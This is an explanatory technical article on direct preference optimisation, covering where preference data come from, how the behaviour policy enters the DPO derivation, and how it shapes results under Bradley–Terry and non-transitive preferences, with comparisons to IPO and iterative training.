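# What direct preference optimisation assumes about the policies that generated its data

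## What are preference data, and what does DPO do with them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a judge preferred. Training makes the preferred responses more probable relative to the others. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Developers still use DPO, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage in the training of a new open model.

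Developers use DPO late in training. They first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model. DPO then trains on preferences, usually starting from the SFT model and measuring change against it. Sometimes the SFT model also generated the responses in the preference data.

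### One pair, from prompt to label

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the best-known preference datasets, using 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they drew four different models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, and had each write a response. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as a reminder to be honest, so that the same model's behaviour varied. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score.

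Suppose the prompt asks why sunsets are red, and the models drawn are gpt-3.5-turbo, Vicuna-33B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Pythia-12B, whose responses get (invented) average scores of 4.5, 4, 3.75 and 1.5. DPO needs a pair of responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a common way to select them, which is to take the response with the highest average as the chosen one and pick the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Here the response from gpt-3.5-turbo becomes the chosen one, y_w, and the response from Vicuna-33B might become the rejected one, y_l. DPO uses only these two responses and the prompt x, as a triple (x, y_w, y_l), and discards the scores, the principles and the names of the models.

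This last step makes the responses in the finished dataset somewhat better on average than those the pool of models wrote, because the best of the four always enters the pair, while each of the others has a one-in-three chance.

The judge can also be a person. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) rate each response for overall helpfulness and then rank the two. Their instructions put the user's main request first, so if the user asks who won a match, an answer that names the right winner but gets the date and venue wrong beats one that names the wrong winner.

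### Who writes the responses

Writing responses and judging them are separate jobs, and preference datasets differ a good deal in where the responses come from. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the SFT model that DPO is about to train writes both responses. Responses from the model about to be trained are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy. Lambert points out that people who work with preferences use "on-policy" more loosely than the rest of reinforcement learning does. Strictly, the newest version of the model must have produced the data, but in preference training, data from a recent checkpoint or a closely related model also counts.

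A practical reason for the looseness is that developers usually fix a DPO dataset before training starts, so after the first update even the SFT model's responses come from an older copy of the model being trained. Some teams collect new comparisons on each new checkpoint (Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2). A team that pools these batches then trains on responses from several older copies.

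The responses in UltraFeedback come from many models, which need not include the one being trained. From prompts they had already used for fine-tuning, the Tülu 3 team made 96,911 pairs in which other models wrote both responses and 19,444 in which their own SFT model wrote one of the two. *Tulu 3* calls the smaller set on-policy, although other models wrote half of its responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) includes both UltraFeedback and the Tülu data among five widely used open datasets for DPO.

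A newer design takes both responses from models other than the one being trained and uses no judge to rank them. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025), every chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that the gap in quality between the two responses matters most and uses a model's size as a proxy for the quality of its answers. The Instella-MoE developers trained their model on the same Qwen pairs.

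People also write responses. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages, all but 8,576 of them submitted by people. Annotators ranked the alternative replies to each prompt. Some contributors may have used automated tools to enter text, so people may not have written every message they submitted.

### Policies, and the distance between them

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each response or action in each situation. A language model is a policy. It assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

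We write π for the policy being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that DPO compares it with, usually the SFT model. The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever policy or mixture of policies produced the responses in the dataset. For the raw responses in UltraFeedback, μ(y|x) is the probability of y averaged over the 17 models and each model's random principles. The selection of pairs then shifts this mixture towards better answers. The two responses in a pair are not quite independent draws from μ, because the four models used for each prompt are always different. A group of human writers also counts as a behaviour policy, though nobody can calculate its probabilities.

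To say how far one policy has moved from another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". Let π_ref give each a probability of 0.5, and let π give them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

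Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the policies. In the same example, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about 0.51, because the average is now over the responses that π_ref would give. RLHF uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), where a response adds a lot to the divergence if π produces it often and π_ref hardly ever would.

### The two-stage route

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, so the older method is worth following through. It has two stages after supervised fine-tuning.

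The first stage turns comparisons into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each response has a score r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. To build a reward model, the developer takes a copy of the SFT model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the copy to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

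The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a fresh response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts probability towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to the reference policy, so a smaller β lets the model move further from that policy to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the model's answers, and it keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason relates to authorship because the SFT model wrote the compared responses in the standard pipeline, which makes the reward model most trustworthy on text that the SFT model would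 plausibly write.

Some accounts of DPO use terms from reinforcement learning. A state is the situation in which a policy has to choose, and an action is what it chooses. RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, but the state can also be a half-written response and the action the next token. Suppose the response so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the policy adds "Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "Sydney" with probability 0.4 and then stops. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The value of the state is the expected reward from there, which is 0.6. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the state, so it is 0.4 for "Canberra" and −0.6 for "Sydney". These numbers depend on the policy. An optimal policy would always add "Canberra", so under it the state has a value of 1, and the advantages,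 called optimal advantages, are 0 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney". Accounts of DPO in terms of regret, which is roughly the value lost compared with the optimal policy, therefore depend on which policy they assume will continue the response.

### The DPO loss

DPO reaches for the same goal in one stage, with no separate reward model and no fresh responses during training. For a single triple, the loss to minimise is

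−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

and the full loss is the average of this over the dataset. Each of the two ratios compares the probability that a response has now with the probability it had under the reference policy. The logarithm of the ratio is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward of the response: the score that DPO assigns to it, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels in the subtraction. The rest of the expression is the Bradley–Terry model again, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. In words, the loss is small when the model has moved towards the chosen response by more than it has moved towards the rejected one.

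At the start of training, π and π_ref are normally the same model, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected response by 10, which is a modest change for a response several hundred tokens long. The implicit rewards are then 1 and −1, the model's probability for the recorded preference is σ(2), or 0.88, and the loss drops to 0.13.

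Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is better. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so pairs that the model already orders correctly gradually lose their influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues report that without the weighting the model can degenerate.

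The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. It would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 5 and the rejected response's had fallen by 25. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall. The loss for this pair does not determine which other responses gain the lost probability.

Developers often adjust the formula slightly. Both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use a version that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the response, which should reduce the pull towards long answers. This also changes the scale of β, so the value of 5 that *Olmo 3* reports is not directly comparable with the 0.1 above.

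DPO computes the loss for each pair from β and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both π and π_ref. It does not use the behaviour policy μ. If one file of comparisons contained responses from the SFT model and another contained responses typed by people, but the texts and labels were identical, DPO would compute the same loss from both and make the same updates. The source of the responses can affect the result only by changing which responses are in the file and how often they appear.

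The formula does not contain μ, but the reasoning behind it may still have relied on μ. In their outline, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from π_ref, and when the original SFT model is unavailable, they fit a replacement for π_ref to the preferred responses. Practitioners have since run the same loss on outputs from 17 assorted models, and on outputs from pairs of Qwen models that had no part in the training. Does DPO assume anything about the behaviour policy that would make some of these uses sound and others not?

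## Where does the behaviour policy enter the reward-model derivation?

The behaviour policy μ enters the original derivation of DPO only at the last step, which averages the loss for a single pair over a dataset. μ determines how much each pair counts in that average. If the derivation's assumptions hold and data are plentiful, these weights do not change the policy that DPO finds.

### From a reward to the best policy

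Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective. For one prompt x and any reward function r, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ π(y|x) [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Without the reward term, this would be the KL divergence between π and π_ref. To absorb the reward, define a new policy

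π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise becomes

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective is the one that minimises the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*. Each probability under π* is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Computing π* directly is infeasible for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

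### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Both rewards in a Bradley–Terry comparison contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels from their difference:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( β log( π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x) ) − β log( π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x) ) ).

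The optimal policy and the reference policy are now enough to predict the labels. The DPO loss comes from replacing π* with the policy being trained and choosing that policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all reward functions that differ only in that level have the same optimal policy, and that exactly one of them has the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) is 1. The proof assumes that π_ref gives every response a positive probability, but not that any of the responses were sampled from π_ref. The paper gives separate advice on choosing a reference policy.

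### Where the average brings in μ

Let p be the true probability that a judge prefers y_1 to y_2, and let p_π be the probability that the policy π implies through the formula above. If the same pair came up again and again, the average DPO loss on it would be

−p log p_π − (1 − p) log(1 − p_π).

This equals KL(p ‖ p_π), the divergence between the true and fitted label probabilities, plus a term that depends only on p. Averaging over prompts and over pairs from μ gives the population loss, the value that the loss approaches as the dataset grows:

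L(π) = average over pairs from μ of KL(p ‖ p_π) + constant.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) write the same average in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, but replace μ with the number of times each pair appears. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also derives an expected divergence, with pairs drawn from an unknown sampling distribution.

No divergence can be negative, and each is zero only when the fitted probability equals the true one. A policy that matches the true probability on every pair therefore minimises the average, whatever the weights are. Under Bradley–Terry, π* is such a policy. The two responses don't have to be independent draws, so the argument also covers UltraFeedback, where they always come from different models.

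Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a version for independent draws, in which DPO has the same solution for every μ that gives all responses positive probability if and only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive the invariance without using the reward. They assume that a single policy in the class minimises the expected loss on every possible pair, so this policy cannot depend on the distribution of responses.

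### Three responses and two writers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Let π_ref give each a probability of 1/3, and let β be 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the target π* is about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

Two writers supply the data. The strong writer produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the weak writer produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Each pair is two independent draws. When both draws are the same response, the loss is the same for every policy, so the table excludes those pairs. It gives the share of each remaining comparison and the typical error in the estimated reward gap after 1,000 of them.

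| Pair | Probability that the first wins | Share, strong writer | Share, weak writer | Standard error, strong writer | Standard error, weak writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 72% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 24% | 24% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 4% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With unlimited labels, DPO can match all three probabilities only by putting A one point above B and B one point above C. Those gaps and the uniform reference policy give the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) for both writers. The implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. They are the original rewards minus log Z(x), which is 1.31 here.

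The weights do affect how much a mistake raises the loss. Suppose a policy has the right gap between A and B but gives B and C equal probability, at about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). Its population loss is 0.021 above the minimum on the strong writer's data and 0.096 above it on the weak writer's, where B is compared with C far more often. The same policy still minimises both losses.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, does depend on the behaviour policy μ. It maximises the probability that the trained policy's response beats a response from μ, minus the KL penalty, so μ is part of the objective. In the formula Chen and colleagues give for the solution, a response gains probability according to its average chance of beating a draw from μ. In the example, with the same penalty strength, the formula gives about (0.405, 0.322,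 0.273) for the strong writer and (0.397, 0.336, 0.268) for the weak one, although the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The condition that Agarwal and colleagues impose explains the difference. For the squared loss, a single policy fits all pairs when preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in reward, but Bradley–Terry probabilities follow a curve.

### Why there are no importance weights

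Off-policy learning usually requires some knowledge of μ. Suppose someone wants the average reward of π* in the example but has only the weak writer's responses. The plain average of their rewards is 0.25, but the average under π* is about 1.57. The standard correction, described in Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is importance sampling. It multiplies each reward by π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), the response's probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Here the weights are about 13.3 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.11 for C, and the weighted average is correct.

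This remedy requires μ or an estimate of it, and the result can be very noisy. Response A makes up one in twenty of the weak writer's responses but contributes about 84% of the weighted total, so one A too many or too few in a small sample would badly distort the result. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model training, where a few tokens that were unlikely under μ can dominate an update. When the data come from an unknown mixture of models, the ratios aren't available. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with that case by learning to simulate what the new policy would do.

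The behaviour policy doesn't affect the quantity DPO estimates, which is the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B. That probability depends only on the two responses and the judge. A policy that produces the pair more often gives DPO more evidence about the probability but doesn't change it. Average reward, by contrast, is taken over a policy's own responses, so it changes when the policy changes.

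Some researchers nevertheless add importance weights to preference learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies them when fitting a separate reward model. It weights each comparison by the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and refits the reward model after every policy update. If some reward function in the class fitted every pair, these weights would not change the fitted reward model given unlimited data. They help when the reward model cannot fit every pair, because they make it prioritise accuracy on the responses that the current policy produces.

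### Rare pairs and finite data

With a limited number of labels, the choice of writer affects how precisely each reward gap is estimated, even when every assumption holds. In the table, only about 45 of the strong writer's 1,000 comparisons are between B and C, and the standard error of the gap between B and C is more than twice that of the gap between A and B. The reverse is true for the weak writer.

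*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) explains such errors with an electrical analogy, in which each response is a junction and each comparison is a wire between two junctions. The error in an estimated gap depends on the effective resistance between the two responses, which takes into account every route through the network. In the strong writer's data, about 70% of the information on the gap between B and C comes from their comparisons with A. With only the 45 direct comparisons, the standard error would be 0.34 instead of 0.18.

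Han and colleagues' error bound has a second term, which shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected. They also show that the estimates can converge even when comparisons are spread very unevenly across pairs. Suppose each pair among n items enters the data independently with its own probability. As n grows, all the estimated gaps converge to the true ones if the score range stays bounded and the smallest probability stays somewhat above (log n)/n, however large the others are.

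Comparisons can link every item in a dataset and still give poor estimates of how far apart some items are. Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO inherits consistency (convergence to the truth as data grow) under suitable assumptions, citing Bong and Rinaldo (2021), *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. The error rates in that paper depend on how well the comparisons connect the items. In one of its examples, d items form a long chain, and each is compared only with those within W places of it. The standard measure of connectivity then scales as W²/d³, so doubling the number of items with W fixed cuts it to about an eighth. A dataset that only compared responses of nearly equal quality would have this shape and would give a poor estimate of the gap between the best and worst responses.

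These errors change the policy more when β is small, because in DPO the error in the log-probability ratio equals the error in the reward gap divided by β. Overestimating the gap between B and C by 0.18 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.2 when β is 1, and by about 6 when β is 0.1.

Very small samples may have no finite solution. Han and colleagues restate Ford's 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. With 20 comparisons from the strong writer (14 of A with B, five of A with C and one of B with C), the probability that C loses every time is about 0.39. When that happens, the loss keeps falling as the probability of C goes to zero.

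Real preference data look more like this last case than like the table. If a dataset supplies one pair per prompt, as the Tülu 3 recipe does for UltraFeedback, the comparison network for each prompt contains a single comparison with a single result. DPO can still learn from such data, but only because a neural network generalises from one prompt to similar ones. The theory of comparison networks does not describe this generalisation, so its error rates can help identify which datasets will cause trouble but can't predict the size of the error in a trained language model.

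### What the argument requires

The conclusion that μ affects only the weights rests on four conditions.

1. The label depends only on the prompt and the two texts. A judge may respond to a model's recognisable style, which is part of the text, but not to a model's name shown beside it. Pooling two files whose judges have different tastes also breaks the condition, because the chance that A beats B then depends on which file the pair came from. So can selecting pairs by score, since the same noisy scores decide both which pairs enter the dataset and who wins. The Tülu 3 rule, which pairs the best of four responses with a random lower-scoring one, is harmless if the judge's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. Each response then comes first with a probability proportional to exp(r), so whenever A and B form the pair, the odds that A is the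 chosen one are exp(r_A − r_B), as Bradley–Terry requires.

2. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function. This rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also rules out certainty, because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, and a judge who always gives the same verdict on a pair pushes the fitted gap towards infinity.

3. The policy class contains π*, and training finds it. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the derivation treats the probability of every response to every prompt as free to vary separately, whereas a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. If the class does contain the target, DPO recovers the RLHF policy. If it doesn't, the result generally depends on how often each pair appears.

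4. For each prompt, the comparisons connect all the responses that matter. Suppose one model writes only A or B, another writes only C or D, and judges compare each model's responses only with each other. The data then fix the gap between A and B and the gap between C and D, but no amount of it shows whether A is better than C. Different prompts need no such links, because each has its own normalising constant. A response that never appears in any comparison has no link either, so the labels leave its reward undetermined. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the original argument for DPO relies on coverage of this kind without stating it formally.

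## What does the behaviour policy decide when the model is wrong?

If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, or the policy class is too small to contain the target policy π*, no available policy matches the true preference probability on every pair. DPO training then reduces errors on some pairs at the expense of others, and the behaviour policy μ determines which pairs count most. The choice of μ can therefore change which response the trained policy makes most likely, and more data from the same μ does not remove this dependence.

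### Annotators who disagree

Suppose annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. Half rank them A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B. If a random annotator labels each pair according to their own ranking, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.5.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three probabilities. A beats B 60% of the time, which puts A 0.41 points above B, and B beats C 90% of the time, which puts B 2.20 points above C. A would then be 2.60 points above C and beat it 93% of the time, but A actually beats C only half the time.

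Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", information that affects the label but isn't given to the model. The instructions to annotators can also be hidden context. One widely used Anthropic dataset combines comparisons that people judged on helpfulness with others that they judged on harmlessness, and a model trained on both must fit them with a single set of scores.

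### DPO matches win rates

What DPO does with such preferences follows from a short calculation. Assume that the policy is unrestricted, so it can give the responses any implicit rewards, and that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. Write s_i for the implicit reward of response i, P_ij for the true probability that i beats j, and Q_ij = σ(s_i − s_j) for the fitted probability. The derivative of the average loss on the pair with respect to s_i is Q_ij − P_ij. Since the pair turns up with a probability proportional to μ_i μ_j, the derivative of the whole loss is proportional to

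μ_i Σ_j μ_j (Q_ij − P_ij).

At the minimum this is zero for every response. Dividing by μ_i gives the condition that Chen and colleagues derive for DPO:

Σ_j μ_j Q_ij = Σ_j μ_j P_ij.

The right-hand side is the win rate of response i against μ, the probability that i beats a fresh draw from μ (a draw of i itself counts as half a win). The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. DPO therefore predicts every response's win rate correctly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

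The condition also means that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their win rates against μ. If s_i is larger than s_k, then i has a higher fitted chance than k of beating any given opponent, so its fitted win rate is higher and, by the condition, so is its true win rate. The response with the highest win rate therefore gains the most relative to π_ref.

This example uses the three responses above, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The policy μ produces A, B and C with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) in one dataset and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) in the other.

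| Response | Win rate, mostly C | DPO policy, mostly C | Win rate, mostly A and B | DPO policy, mostly A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.545 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The annotators are the same in both cases, and 60% of them prefer A to B. When most responses are C, however, DPO makes B more than four times as likely as A, and its fitted probability that A beats B is only 0.18. This happens because B beats C very often and most comparisons involve C. The win rate of A minus that of B is 0.1(μ_A + μ_B) − 0.4μ_C, so B has the higher win rate whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the responses.

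Adding a weak model to the pool that generates responses could therefore change the order of two good responses that the weak model never generates. The scores rank responses exactly by win rate only if the responses in each pair are drawn independently. If some responses are mostly compared with weak ones and others mostly with strong ones, the fitted scores still reproduce each response's win rate against the responses it was paired with, but those win rates are no longer comparable. This applies to pairs from UltraFeedback, because they are selected using the scores the responses were given in that dataset.

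### An election in which μ picks the candidates

With a uniform μ, ranking by win rate is the same as ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to uniformly drawn pairs ranks the alternatives by Borda count, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat preference learning in general as implicit voting. The win-rate condition extends the Borda result to other behaviour policies. In the dataset that is mostly C, the ranking is the one Borda count would give if eight copies of C stood against one of A and one of B.

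Borda count also does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps most users a little but hurts poorer students a lot. Averaging each response's value over users could give the opposite result. The same paper shows that annotators, like voters, can have a reason to misreport their preferences. As a remedy, it proposes learning a distribution of scores for each response, which at least reveals where the labels conflict.

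### An objective that contains μ

The DPO derivation never asks for a policy that wins against μ. A family of objectives called ΨPO does so openly. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, take any non-decreasing function Ψ and maximise

(average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over y from π and y′ from μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with a particular reward, namely

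g(y) = average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over y′ from μ,

so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

Let Ψ(q) be the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ drawn from μ gives r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every y, so the best policy doesn't depend on μ and is the one that RLHF and DPO find. IPO instead uses Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(y) the win rate of y against μ, so the best policy can depend on μ.

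DPO and the log-odds version of ΨPO can give different results when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the dataset that is mostly C, ΨPO averages the log-odds and puts B 1.94 points above C, while DPO matches win rates and puts B 1.72 points above C.

IPO and DPO always agree on the ranking if they train on the same independent draws, because both rank by win rate, but they move the policy by different amounts. On the same dataset, IPO gives the policy (0.30, 0.41, 0.29), which is much flatter than DPO's (0.16, 0.71, 0.13).

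IPO was designed to give a flatter solution than DPO. If one of two responses always wins, DPO sends the loser's probability to zero however large β is. With a uniform reference and a uniform μ, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 when β is 1. Azar and colleagues ran both methods on three responses, comparing each pair once, with no cycle in the preferences. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

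One of their experiments seems to contradict the shared ranking. With four responses whose preferences include a cycle, they report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the response that loses to no other, while DPO favours one that beats a single rival 99% of the time. They started from a uniform reference policy, so exact minimisers of the two losses on the same independent draws could not differ in this way. The difference probably comes from the sampled preferences or the optimisation.

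The IPO loss that developers compute doesn't use the probabilities of μ either. For each pair it is

( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²,

so the model aims at the same gap on every pair, and μ acts only through the pairs in the file. The proof that this loss leads to the ΨPO solution does assume that both responses are independent draws from the same μ.

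### Choosing μ to get the ranking right

Chen and colleagues show that no fixed μ guarantees a sensible ranking. A response is a Condorcet winner if it beats each of the others more than half the time. For every μ that gives all responses positive probability, there are preferences for which IPO ranks some other response above the Condorcet winner. The theorems in this group are about IPO with a uniform reference policy, but they concern only the order of win rates, so they also apply to DPO.

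A μ chosen for the particular preferences can do better. If nearly all draws from μ are the Condorcet winner, its win rate is close to one half, because it is mostly compared with itself. Every other response's win rate is below one half, so the winner ranks first. To choose such a μ, the developer must know at least roughly which response is best. It helps that, as Chen and colleagues note, good language models and human writers tend to produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would.

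Getting the whole order right is harder. Even when the majority preferences form a consistent order, in some cases the choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last, and in others no μ reproduces the order. Every μ gives the right order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the probability that i beats k is at least as high as both the probability that i beats j and the probability that j beats k. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, and so do some that violate Bradley–Terry. The preferences in the example with A, B and C do not, since A only draws with C although B beats C 90% of the time.

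Even when μ doesn't change the order of the responses, it can change the gaps between them. For strongly transitive preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ towards better responses widens IPO's gap between two responses if their win probabilities meet a certain condition. The leading responses meet it when a few good ones compete and many bad ones lose to all of them. In the previous section's example, IPO makes A 1.18 times as likely as B on the weak writer's data and 1.25 times as likely on the strong writer's, so the better training data gives a less varied model.

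The corresponding theorem for DPO is weaker. It shows that a small shift of μ towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-ranked response, reduces a weighted sum of the gaps, up to an error term that is negligible only if the gaps are already large. Under Bradley–Terry, the shift has no effect on DPO.

### When the trained model writes the next dataset

Many developers train in rounds, with the latest model writing some of the new responses. Chen and colleagues model this with two numbers, λ and γ. A share λ of the next behaviour policy comes from the current model, π_t, and the rest comes from a fixed source. The next reference policy is proportional to π_t^γ π_ref^(1−γ), so γ = 0 keeps the original reference and γ = 1 replaces it with the current model in every round.

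Consider a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + c, and let the reference policy and the fixed source be uniform. The uniform policy is a resting point for both methods. It becomes unstable, and the policy circles around it without settling, when

γ² + c²λ² / (3β²) > 1 for IPO, and γ² + 16c²λ² / (3β²) ≥ 1 for DPO.

With β = 0.1, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, DPO starts to cycle when each response beats the next about 54% of the time, and IPO when it does so about 67% of the time. DPO's threshold is lower because it converts win rates into log-odds, which change about four times as fast as probabilities near one half. A larger β, more data from the fixed source and a more stable reference each make training steadier, and Chen and colleagues prove that both methods converge if these adjustments are large enough.

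The danger with consistent preferences is that the policy collapses onto a single response. If γ = 1 and preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity, the probability of the top response goes to 1 under both methods. For DPO under Bradley–Terry, this happens only because the reference is updated each round. Each round multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β) whatever μ is, so t rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by t. With a fixed reference, every round would return the same π*.

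To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues took prompts from HelpSteer that had at least four responses. In this dataset, people score each response on five attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference between the two responses' scores into a preference probability. Of the 7,497 resulting sets of preferences, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They then simulated the update rules on these two groups without training a language model.

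The simulations mostly agreed with the theory. On the cyclic sets, DPO's swings grew as β fell and as the on-policy share rose, but γ had little effect. On the strongly transitive sets, concentration came mainly from a smaller β, and more on-policy data slightly reduced it.

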